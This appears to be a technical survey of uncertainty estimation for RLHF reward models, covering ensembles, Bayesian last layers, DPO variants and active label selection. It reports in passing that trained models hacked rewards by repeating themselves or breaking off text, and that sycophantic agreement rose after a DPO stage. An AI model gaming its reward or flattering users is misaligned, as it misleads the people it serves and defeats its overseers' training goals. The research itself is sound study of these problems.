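RLHF started out with a rough posterior. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward predictors, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and rewarded the agent with the average of their scores. They used the disagreement between predictors only to choose which clips to show people. The system gathered ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, used each predictor to predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

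This rule is meant to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. If all three predictors give clip A a 50% chance of being preferred, they predict that people would split evenly, and one more label would change their estimates little. If they give it 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is still 50%, but at least two of them must be wrong, and a label would help show which.

In Christiano and colleagues' tests with simulated labels, this rule performed worse than random choice on some tasks. They called it "a crude approximation" and would have preferred to estimate the value of each answer before asking for it, which is close to what active IRD did a year later. Labels already cost about as much as computing, so the researchers expected diminishing returns from saving more labels, which is what an ensemble uses extra computing to do.

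### Choosing comparisons for a language model

Labels for language models take longer to collect. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) calculated that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. During Gleave's internship at DeepMind, they tested whether an ensemble could reduce the number of comparisons needed.

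Every member of the ensemble began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. The researchers gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network on that copy's own random half of the labeled comparisons.

The comparisons came from an existing set of about 93,000 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the program drew 16 of them at random and revealed the human label for one, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried four ways of choosing the one:

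- at random;
- the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%;
- the comparison that a randomly picked member scored highest, a method known as Thompson sampling;
- the comparison on which the members disagreed most.

None of the other three rules did significantly better than random choice. The same was true with 1,024 labels, and when the researchers tested the reward models on summaries of news articles. The 50% rule failed because people often disagree about the comparisons it picks, so a single label is mostly noise. The disagreement rule was supposed to avoid this problem. By Gleave and Irving's count, a similar rule in 2017 had saved labels on about three quarters of the robot and Atari tasks.

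To test whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, the researchers trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and measured how far each prediction was from the truth. The rank correlation between this error and the members' disagreement was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. The researchers calculated that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error. The ordinary probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that when the model gave the favored summary a 70% chance, people chose it about 70% of the time. The probabilities were therefore a good guide to the overall error rate, but the members' disagreement gave little indication of which predictions were wrong.

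A correlation of 0.36 is low, but even a perfect posterior would fall short of 1, because it gives only the typical size of an error, and the actual error on any one comparison varies by chance. Suppose that errors are normally distributed and typically twice as large on half of the comparisons as on the other half. A posterior that sorted the comparisons perfectly into these halves would have a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the size of the error. If errors were typically four times as large on one half as on the other, the correlation would be about 0.60.

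The failure to beat random choice is therefore stronger evidence than the correlation, although it has other possible causes. Summarization is a narrow task, so a random sample may already cover most of what there is to learn. The program was also limited to existing pairs of summaries, and newly written pairs might have been more informative.

### Members that share their mistakes

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too similar. All of them were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs relatively few labels because it changes the pretrained model only slightly, but this also keeps the members close to each other. If the pretrained model leads one member to misjudge a response, it probably leads the others to misjudge it in the same way.

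Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part that all members share, with variance C, and an individual part, with variance D. For an ensemble of k members:

variance of the average score's error = C + D/k

expected variance between members = D

Suppose an ensemble has three members whose errors have a shared part with variance C = 0.9 and an individual part with variance D = 0.1. The error of the average score then has a variance of about 0.93, but the variance between members is only 0.1. Adding members would reduce the error variance to 0.9 at best, and their disagreement still wouldn't measure the shared part. If the shared part made up the same fraction of the error for every response, a developer could correct for it by multiplying the disagreement by a constant. But if it is large for some responses and small for others, the developer can't tell from the disagreement which responses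 have the large shared errors.

This diagnosis remained a conjecture, because Gleave and Irving did not train an ensemble from separately pretrained models. A simpler problem is that small ensembles give very noisy estimates of variance. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of the estimate is 100% of the variance with 3 members and 22% with 42. This drop in noise could explain part of the rise in correlation from 0.25 to 0.36. Gleave and Irving extrapolated that thousands of members might be enough, but most of this noise is already gone with 42, so further gains may be smaller than they hoped.

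They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. They also suggested training a network to generate the parameters of many reward models, which would take less memory than storing them all.

### Cheaper ensembles

Memory is the most obvious cost of an ensemble. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three designs. A reward model consists of a large body with M parameters, which turns a response into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer with L parameters, which turns the features into a score. An adapter is a small set of A extra parameters that adjusts the body without changing its original parameters. With k members, the designs need:

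- full ensemble: k(M + L) parameters
- shared body: M + kL parameters
- shared body with adapters: M + kL + kA parameters

The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and ensembles of three members. They could not run the full ensemble during reinforcement learning because it required loading several large reward models at once. Of the two more efficient designs, adapters did slightly better on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with follow-up questions, scoring 4.35 ± 0.12 against 4.20 ± 0.10. Adapters alone performed poorly, so the researchers first had to fine-tune the whole model body on part of the preference data.

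All the ensembles led to better responses than a single reward model did, as judged by GPT-4, but the benefit seems to have come from averaging. The researchers also tried pessimism, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average score, much like the adjusted reward that Hahami and colleagues later derived. This did about as well as the plain average. If the models' disagreement had shown where the scores were too high, subtracting it should have helped. An average over three models is still one number per response, so Zhang and colleagues mainly gained a better point estimate.

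Two other teams had published work on ensembles shortly before. Coste, Anwar and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), according to Zhang and colleagues. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, compared ensembles whose members differ from pretraining onward with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning. It concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Separate pretraining cannot remove errors that labelers make consistently, because every member learns from the same labels.

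Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble like that of Coste and colleagues as a baseline in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses.

| Base model and number of training comparisons | Single reward model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5% | 65.2% |
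| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 75.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 77.5% | 78.2% |

The gains are small, and in one case the ensemble was worse than a single model.

WARM, a method by Ramé and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues contrast with their own, reduces the compute needed to run an ensemble by averaging the reward models' parameters instead of their scores. The developer still has to train every model, but the resulting network takes no more compute to run than any one of them. It produces only a single score, a point estimate, so there is no disagreement between models left to measure.

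### Measuring uncertainty from a single model

The Laplace approximation avoids training several models. It starts from one trained reward model, which sits at or near the peak of the posterior, and measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameters move away from the peak. There are three steps:

1. Train the reward model as usual.
2. Compute H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters.
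3. Treat the posterior as a normal distribution centered on the trained parameters, with covariance H⁻¹.

For example, suppose the only unknown is the difference in reward between responses A and B, and about 73% of labelers prefer A. Ordinary training estimates this difference as 1 regardless of the number of labelers. With n labelers, the second derivative is n × 0.73 × 0.27, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 for 10 labelers and 0.23 for 100.

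H is far too large to use for a whole network. For InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, it would have 36 billion billion entries. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) adds that computing H requires a pass over all the comparisons, whose number keeps growing, and that the result may not define a valid normal distribution. The paper therefore applies the approximation only to its model's final layer, which has about 512 parameters, so H has about 262,000 entries.

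*RewardUQ*, a 2026 comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, uses a simplified form of this Bayesian last layer. If z is the list of features that the body computes for a response, then:

standard deviation of the reward = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

H = λI + sum over comparisons of d dᵀ

Here d is the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Suppose the features are politeness and medical detail, and in 99 comparisons the responses differed by one unit in politeness and not at all in medical detail. With λ = 1, the diagonal entries of H are 100 and 1. The standard deviation of the reward is then 0.1 for a response with one unit of politeness and 1 for a response with one unit of medical detail.

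The method treats everything below the final layer as certain. If those layers compute the same features for a dangerous medical answer as for a sound one, the posterior cannot be any more uncertain about the dangerous answer. IRD had a similar problem in Lavaland when a classifier labeled lava as familiar terrain before IRD was applied.

The table compares the running costs for a reward model with 7 billion parameters, assuming a final layer of 4,096 parameters and adapters of 20 million parameters each.

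| Method | Stored numbers | Passes through the body per response |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 7 billion | 1 |
| Full ensemble of three | 21 billion | 3 |
| Three final layers on a shared body | 7 billion + 12,000 | 1 |
| Three adapters on a shared body | 7.06 billion | 3 |
| Weight averaging | 7 billion | 1 |
| Bayesian last layer | 7 billion + 17 million | 1 |

Older Bayesian methods for preferences need much more computation and memory. Many use Gaussian processes, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. When Cercola and colleagues ran one of these methods on a 10-dimensional optimization problem, it ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while their last-layer method completed all 4,000.

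They also used the last-layer posterior to choose comparisons for a 70-million-parameter language model, with another reward model used in place of human labelers. After 1,400 comparisons, their best version correctly predicted 59.7% of new comparisons, against 56.1% for a reward model trained on randomly chosen pairs (both averaged over three runs). After 3,500 comparisons, in a single run, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%.

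Uncertainty-guided choice did better here than in Gleave and Irving's work, possibly because Cercola and colleagues chose among newly generated responses instead of from a fixed set of pairs. But the baseline got slightly worse with more than twice as many labels, which suggests the measurements are noisy. The best version in the longer run was the one that gave no weight to uncertainty when choosing the second response of each pair.

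### Comparing the methods in 2026

Most studies of uncertainty in reward models tried only one method. *RewardUQ* (2026) tests four under the same conditions: 20 small networks on a shared body, eight adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout. Dropout switches off a random part of the final layer's input, and repeating this 20 times gives 20 scores for the same response. *RewardUQ* trains models of 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tests them on RewardBench. It uses adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because those methods need more computing.

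An ensemble's spread can easily be misleading in two ways. Members that train on the same features can drift toward the same answer, so one penalty discourages each member from moving far from its random starting values. A second penalty keeps the scores centered on zero. Without it, two members that agree on every comparison could appear to disagree by 10 points because one scores every response 10 points higher.

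Each method gives an interval for the reward of each response, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The researchers rank the methods by this score:

score = CT / (T + 0.2 × F) − CF / (F + 0.2 × T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them. Suppose a reward model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident in 40 of those predictions and in 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. It scores 40/84 − 5/36, or about 0.34. If it were confident in every prediction, like a point estimate, it would score 80/84 − 20/36, or about 0.40. A high rank therefore doesn't prove that a posterior is better than none. The researchers partly guard against this by first requiring reasonable calibration when they choose each method's settings, and they acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs.

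The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the body unchanged did much better when the body had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons, than when it was a general language model. Most earlier studies started from general models, which may explain some of their disappointing results. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

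*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates separately. Its results therefore apply to benchmark responses. They don't show whether the intervals widen for the responses a language model finds by optimizing against a reward model, where a developer would most need them to.

### Reward models with a built-in distribution

Some recent methods build the distribution into the reward model from the start. Duan and colleagues represent each response by a list of nonnegative factors and compute its reward as a weighted sum of them, using the same weights for all responses. Both the factors and the weights have probability distributions, with priors that push most of them toward zero. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so they use variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simpler distribution during training to bring it as close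 as possible to the posterior. The method adds few parameters.

With Gemma 2B and 40,000 comparisons, this method reached 72.5% on RewardBench, compared with 65.2% for the ensemble. It also reduced the bias toward longer responses, which all members of an ensemble could share. On a set of hard comparisons in which the worse response was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. The researchers credit much of this to the priors, which suppress misleading factors. Most of their tests measure the accuracy of the scores rather than of the uncertainty estimates.

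The gains from reinforcement learning are smaller than Duan and colleagues report. They say average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 75.0% for one Llama model and from 55.7% to 62.3% for another. But the benchmark scores they list for the two original models average 67.5% and 62.1%, which leaves gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two thirds of the larger gain comes from a single trivia benchmark. In a blind test on 50 pairs, two human experts preferred the first trained model 51% of the time and the original 31% of the time, with ties for the rest.

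Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, come closer to Berkeley's idea of a system that keeps learning about its goal. Their reward model takes up to 16 labeled comparisons as part of its input in training, so it can adapt to new preferences later without retraining. It outputs two numbers for each response, a score and a measure of evidence. The scores give μ, the usual Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the first response. The evidence for the two responses adds up to a total, τ. Together they define a distribution over the true probability, with mean μ and:

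standard deviation = √( μ(1 − μ) / (τ + 1) )

For μ = 0.73, the standard deviation is 0.26 when τ is 2 and 0.06 when τ is 50. The model's output can therefore distinguish a well-established 73% from a guess. More examples also raised its accuracy on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, from 60.5% to 70.8%.

It is less clear that τ reflects what the model has yet to learn. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single comparison with N examples and a uniform prior, the training loss is lowest at:

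τ = 2 + N/λ

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

The developer chooses the constant λ. With λ = 1 and 16 examples, τ is 18 and μ is 0.94. Bayes' rule would give the same distribution if 16 people had judged this pair and all chosen the same response, but the examples concern other prompts. The target for τ therefore depends on how many examples the developer supplies, whether or not they are relevant. A trained network may still become less confident on difficult comparisons, because it cannot fit each one separately.

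### Cost or quality

By 2026, memory and computing demands alone could no longer explain why companies' published recipes leave out a reward posterior. A Bayesian last layer adds about 0.2% to the numbers a 7-billion-parameter reward model stores, and it requires no extra pass through the rest of the model. These demands were a better explanation in 2022, when OpenAI used a single reward model for InstructGPT partly to save computing power.

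The quality of the uncertainty estimates is now the bigger obstacle. Gleave and Irving saw no benefit from using their ensemble to choose comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues found that pessimism added nothing beyond the gains from averaging. Cercola and colleagues report more encouraging results, but with a very small model and a simulated labeler. None of these studies provides an uncertainty estimate that reliably improves the trained language model, which a developer would want to see before replacing a training method that works.

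However, the two explanations are related. The cheap methods save money by sharing one pretrained body, which is also the suspected reason their uncertainty estimates are poor. Pretraining a separate body for each ensemble member might improve the estimates, but it would multiply the cost of one of the most expensive steps in building a language model. Cost may therefore still matter, because a good posterior could be expensive even though a poor one adds almost no cost.

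Company researchers have continued to work on the problem. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind used small networks on top of a shared network to choose more informative comparisons. *RewardUQ* later included this approach in its tests. The method with labeled examples came from one researcher at Google and two at the bank Nubank. These research papers do not establish that either company trained a product this way.

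### Using a posterior to audit a trained model

*The Alignment Auditor* uses a reward posterior to investigate what goal a language model has learned. Bayesian methods are easier to use in an audit than in training, because the auditor can compute the posterior outside the reinforcement learning loop and can collect more evidence if the posterior is wide.

The researchers worked with models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They first trained each model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew which goal the audit should find. They then gave the original and the trained model the same prompts and treated the trained model's output as the preferred one in each pair. They modeled the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features from the language model and inferred it from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a normal prior and variational inference.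 They split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the posterior narrowed and its predictions became more accurate with every round. To check whether the inferred reward was useful, the researchers trained the original model on the posterior's mean. When trained on the mean from the first round, the model hacked the reward by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off abruptly to avoid toxic words. Training on the means from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training with the classifier had. The wide posterior after the first round would have given an auditor a reason to wait. But a point estimate would also have improved with five times as much data, and the researchers did not compare the two.

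They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the inferred reward and a response's distance from the training data. A correlation this high is unsurprising, because when the reward is a weighted sum of features, its variance is a kind of squared distance, so the two are almost certain to rise together. The correlation shows that the method can flag unfamiliar text, but not that its rewards are wrong where the variance is high.

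The ICLR 2026 version of *The Alignment Auditor* adds a test on preferences for helpful responses. The researchers acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex goals. Their method also needs outputs from the pre-RLHF model, which an outside auditor of a commercial system would usually have to get from the company.

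## Direct preference optimization and the loss of the separate reward model, from 2023

Most methods for estimating uncertainty about rewards start from a reward model. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. By the end of that year, developers had used the method to train several open models. Perhaps developers left out the reward posterior because they no longer had a separate reward model for which to estimate it.

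### Deriving DPO

DPO has the same objective as RLHF with a KL penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, derives the method line by line. The first step is the formula for the optimal model under a reward function r, this time including the normalizing constant Z(x):

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

As before, π is the trained model, ρ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so it has far too many terms to compute.

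The second step is to solve the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

A trained model therefore implies a reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. If training made a response more likely, its implied reward went up.

The third step is to subtract the reward of response B from that of response A. Both contain β log Z(x), so it cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log( π(A|x) / ρ(A|x) ) − β log( π(B|x) / ρ(B|x) )

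The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference in reward between two responses. In the last step, the developer puts this difference into the formula and adjusts the language model's parameters to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. Developers fit a reward model in RLHF the same way, except that here the language model takes the reward model's place.

Suppose the original model gives response A a probability of 0.2 and response B a probability of 0.4, and training changes these to 0.4 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the implied reward gap is:

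0.1 × log(0.4 / 0.2) − 0.1 × log(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 0.14

The trained model therefore predicts that about 53% of labelers prefer A, a weak preference for such a large change in behavior. For the model to predict 73%, the gap would have to be 1, so training would have to multiply the odds of A over B by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The size of each training step depends on how wrong the model's prediction was. In the example, the step has a weight of 0.47 if the labeler chose A and 0.53 if they chose B.

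### Why the constant cancels in DPO but not in IRD

Lambert points out that Z(x) depends on the reward function as well as the prompt. DPO compares two responses under the same reward function, so the same Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels.

IRD compares candidate reward functions, and each candidate w has its own constant Z(w). When a robot divides one candidate's posterior probability by another's, the ratio of their constants remains, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate the constants.

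Because the normalizing constant cancels in DPO, computing the likelihood of a labeler's choice takes only four probabilities, two from the trained model and two from the original. This would also make Bayesian inference easier. In principle, a developer could use the likelihood to compute a posterior over language models, each with its own implied reward function. Ordinary DPO keeps only the best-fitting model, so it makes a point estimate of the reward and the behavior at the same time.

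### What a developer loses

After DPO, a developer can still compute the implied reward of any response by running the trained and original models on it, but by then the language model has already learned to maximize that reward. RLHF learns the reward first, so a developer can test the reward model on new responses, average it with others or lower its uncertain scores before using it to train the language model.

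DPO also makes ensembles more awkward to use. A developer with several separate reward models can combine their scores and train one language model on the result, but with DPO each member of the ensemble is itself a language model, so the developer needs some way to combine them into one source of text.

Ordinary DPO also generates no text during training, so responses that become more likely as a side effect are not checked. The loss depends only on the reward gap, so the probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall. Suppose that training lowers A from 0.2 to 0.1 and B from 0.4 to 0.025. The implied gap is then 0.21, which fits a labeler's choice of A better than the gap of 0.14 did, even though the model now gives A half as often as before training. The combined probability of all other responses has risen from 0.4 to 0.875, and the labeler has not judged any of them.

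### Putting uncertainty back into DPO

There are several ways to do this. The simplest starts from a pessimistic reward, r − u, where u is the uncertainty about a response's reward. The same derivation then adds a margin to the implied reward gap:

implied gap + u(chosen response) − u(rejected response)

Suppose u is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, and the labeler chose A. The gap grows from 0.14 to 0.54, which lowers the weight of the training step from 0.47 to 0.37, so the model moves more slowly toward A, the more uncertain response. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes this loss but describes uncertainty estimation for general neural networks as an open problem.

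In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out a weakness in the margin. If u is 0.5 for both responses, the two terms cancel, and training continues as if both rewards were certain. They therefore multiply each response's reward by a factor that shrinks as that reward becomes more uncertain. When the two factors differ, however, β log Z(x) no longer cancels exactly, and their loss leaves it out.

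In tests with GPT-2 Medium on Anthropic's comparison data, the modified loss did better overall than ordinary DPO. But Houliston and colleagues' method requires an outside source for u, such as an ensemble of reward models, so the developer may have to build the kind of model that DPO made unnecessary.

The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows. If a pair has one label, the best fit is therefore an infinite gap, which treats the labeler's choice as certain. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) avoids this by adding a term to the loss. In effect, this optimizes for the worst case among all reward functions that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one, including functions with moderate gaps.

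### An ensemble of language models

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) combine several DPO models. They split the comparisons into equal parts and train one model on each, using adapters and a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. For each response, they take the lowest probability any model gives it, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

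The table shows a simplified example with two models and three possible responses. It omits a correction that makes the models' implied rewards comparable.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest | Lowest, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 40% | 67% | 45% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 10% | 17% | 25% |

The method favors A, the response on which the models agree, much more strongly than an average does.

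There are too many possible responses to rescale their probabilities directly, so the system draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives that response, divided by the probability the chosen model gives it. In the example, model 1 proposes B half the time, but the system accepts B only one time in five. Overall it accepts 60% of proposals. The process takes longer the more the models disagree, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could answer that it does not know after too many rejections. This would be a simple form of the caution CHAI had proposed for a system with a wide reward posterior.

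For their large experiments, they used a faster approximation that combines the models one token at a time. They measured how often an automated judge preferred the trained model to the one it started from. With ordinary DPO, this win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell considerably. With an ensemble of two or three models, it rose and then leveled off. The ensemble's best win rates were 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral 7B, while the better of two rival pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. The test somewhat favored the ensemble, because other language models had written the responses in the dataset, and the rival methods' guarantees don't hold in that case.

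Barla and colleagues also proved that their method needs less complete data than ordinary DPO. Suppose the best model always gives a response that makes up 20% of the dataset, while the rarest response makes up 0.01%. The number of comparisons their method needs is proportional to 1/0.2, or 5. For ordinary DPO, the number depends on the rarest response and is proportional to 1/0.0001, or 10,000.

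The proof covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, and it requires more models than the experiments used. For one prompt with ten possible responses, the formula requires 27 models for 95% confidence. In practice, adding models eventually made the Mistral results worse, because each model had less data to learn from.

### Choosing comparisons with the implied reward

The reward that DPO implies can also help choose which responses people should compare. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had the current model write pairs of responses to a few thousand prompts. They requested labels for the 128 pairs with the largest implied reward gaps, retrained the original model on all the labels so far, and repeated the process. GPT-4 acted as both labeler and judge.

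The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's text to an alternative, which was the original model's text for film reviews and a human-written summary for Reddit posts.

| Task and number of labels | Random pairs | Pairs with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 82% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 90% |
| Reddit summaries, 256 | 55% | 56% |
| Reddit summaries, 512 | 56% | 60% |

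These are averages over nine runs, with standard errors of about one percentage point or less. The models had around 800 million parameters. There was no clear difference after the first 128 labels, as expected, since the implied reward gap is zero for every pair before training.

A large gap in implied reward means the model is confident, so this rule selects the pairs the model seems most certain about. It works by finding pairs the model confidently gets wrong, which lead to large corrections. The results show that the implied reward is useful for choosing which pairs to label, but they don't show that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be. Muldrew and colleagues left a more Bayesian version for future work.

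The gains also may not carry over to stronger models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a similar method with newer language models, selecting prompts on which the model is uncertain, then filtering by reward gap. With equal numbers of labels, random selection was hard to outperform. Gleave and Irving found the same in 2022 with separate reward models, so the lack of a separate reward model probably doesn't explain the difficulty.

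### Why developers adopted DPO

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They preferred DPO because it "required less compute for large-scale models and performed better", especially on tests of following instructions.

DPO needs less computing than PPO for two reasons. It does without PPO's reward model and the second network that predicts future reward, each of which may be about as large as the language model. It also processes existing text, while PPO requires the language model to write new responses throughout training, one token at a time. DPO's computing needs are therefore close to those of training on demonstrations, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). However, DPO cannot explore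 behavior outside its dataset.

Meta partly made up for this by running the process in six rounds. In each one, labelers compared responses from the latest models, and DPO trained mainly on the newest comparisons. Labelers also rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, and Meta discarded pairs in the lower two levels. This removed many doubtful comparisons without estimating uncertainty about the reward.

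Meta kept a separate reward model, however. It trained the model on all the comparisons collected so far and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses for the next set of demonstrations. Meta also filtered training data using scores from the reward model and from a Llama model. The two scores often differed, and Meta kept an example if either was high. A pessimistic developer would have kept only examples where both were high. The differences were a visible sign of uncertainty, but Meta used them to find more good data instead of treating them as a reason for caution.

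### The timing of DPO

RLHF had settled on a point estimate before DPO appeared, so DPO cannot explain that choice. OpenAI had used single reward models for its style and summarization experiments in 2019 and for InstructGPT in 2022. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from that method, in which the reward model is the best fit to the comparisons, so DPO also uses a point estimate. They tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and according to Lambert, developers did not find data and settings that worked well until about the fall of 2023.

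DPO could still have helped keep the reward posterior out of industrial RLHF after 2023, because it gave developers a method that needed less compute and had no obvious place for a posterior. This probably mattered most to small teams, which had struggled to reproduce RLHF and for which a second model was a burden. It explains less about a company like Meta, which trained a reward model anyway.

### DPO in 2025 and 2026

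Many open recipes now use DPO as a middle stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, found that the 7-billion-parameter model did better overall with DPO between demonstrations and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than when it skipped DPO. Lambert lists SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 as other recent models trained with DPO or a variant. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model given 140 DPO updates of 128 pairs each before reinforcement learning.

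This order is a problem for the ensemble method. Barla and colleagues combine their models only when generating text, so reinforcement learning has no single set of parameters to train further. They recommend the method as the last step of training and expected that DPO would usually come last, but in these recipes it does not.

The comparisons have changed too. Nobody judged the responses in many of the pairs used for Olmo 3. Its developers took the preferred response from a large model, such as Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, such as Qwen3-0.6B. The difference in quality makes the pairs useful for training, but they are only indirect evidence of what people want. A posterior computed from them would reflect what distinguishes large models from small ones, and it could become very narrow without getting closer to people's goals.

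Some evidence suggests that this kind of data has side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The rate was lower after training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged than after training only on pairs from a large and a small model.

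The largest companies publish too little for outsiders to tell how much they use DPO. Lambert thinks most labs have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance, and describes DPO as a path to a good model "but not to the best model". According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip training on preferences for reasoning and agent tasks with verifiable rewards.

Some developers have also gone back to separate reward models for open-ended tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026) chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's own current outputs. It used an existing open reward model and trained on the raw score, with a penalty for excessive length. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its judgment, citing evidence that such models generalize better than Bradley-Terry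 reward models and so reduce reward hacking. Both developers could have estimated their reward model's uncertainty, but Rufus-Air's optimized a single score and NVIDIA relied on a more accurate reward model.

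## Commercial incentives and the cost of asking

A company with a separate reward model, such as NVIDIA, may have little commercial reason to estimate its uncertainty. This explanation rests on three claims: companies prefer simple training pipelines, they judge products by users' immediate approval, and users are less pleased with a system that hedges or asks questions. Company documents contain evidence about pipelines and approval, while the evidence about questions comes mostly from experiments. No company is known to have written that it considered a reward posterior and rejected it for any of these reasons, so the link from incentives to the missing posterior is an inference.

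### Why OpenAI gave up continuous labeling

The clearest record of a preference for simplicity dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Ziegler and colleagues described three problems with collecting labels throughout training:

- **Software.** Labeling, reward model training and reinforcement learning all ran at the same time. The system took longer to build, and a bug in any part stopped the whole process.
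- **Debugging.** The researchers could not easily change one part at a time. To find a fault, they often had to switch to a fixed dataset and then switch back.
- **Quality control.** By the time the labeling company, Scale AI, identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's labels. Declines in quality often came to light only after training had finished.

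Label quality was hard to check because the questions had no agreed right answer. When choosing the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with Scale's labelers only 38% of the time on cheerful text and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

Ziegler and colleagues planned to switch to a batched method, in which the reward model would train on one batch of labels and stay fixed during reinforcement learning, and the updated language model would then generate the next batch of outputs. This is simpler, but it does not make uncertainty less useful. They pointed out that batches suit existing methods for choosing which examples to label, including methods that use the model's uncertainty. Their account shows that they were avoiding complexity, but not that a reward posterior was part of it.

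### More complex pipelines

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic describe retraining both the reward model and the language model about once a week, using new comparisons from crowd workers who talked to the latest models. Meta also used a weekly schedule for Llama 2, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls such repeated labeling and retraining effective but expensive and time-consuming.

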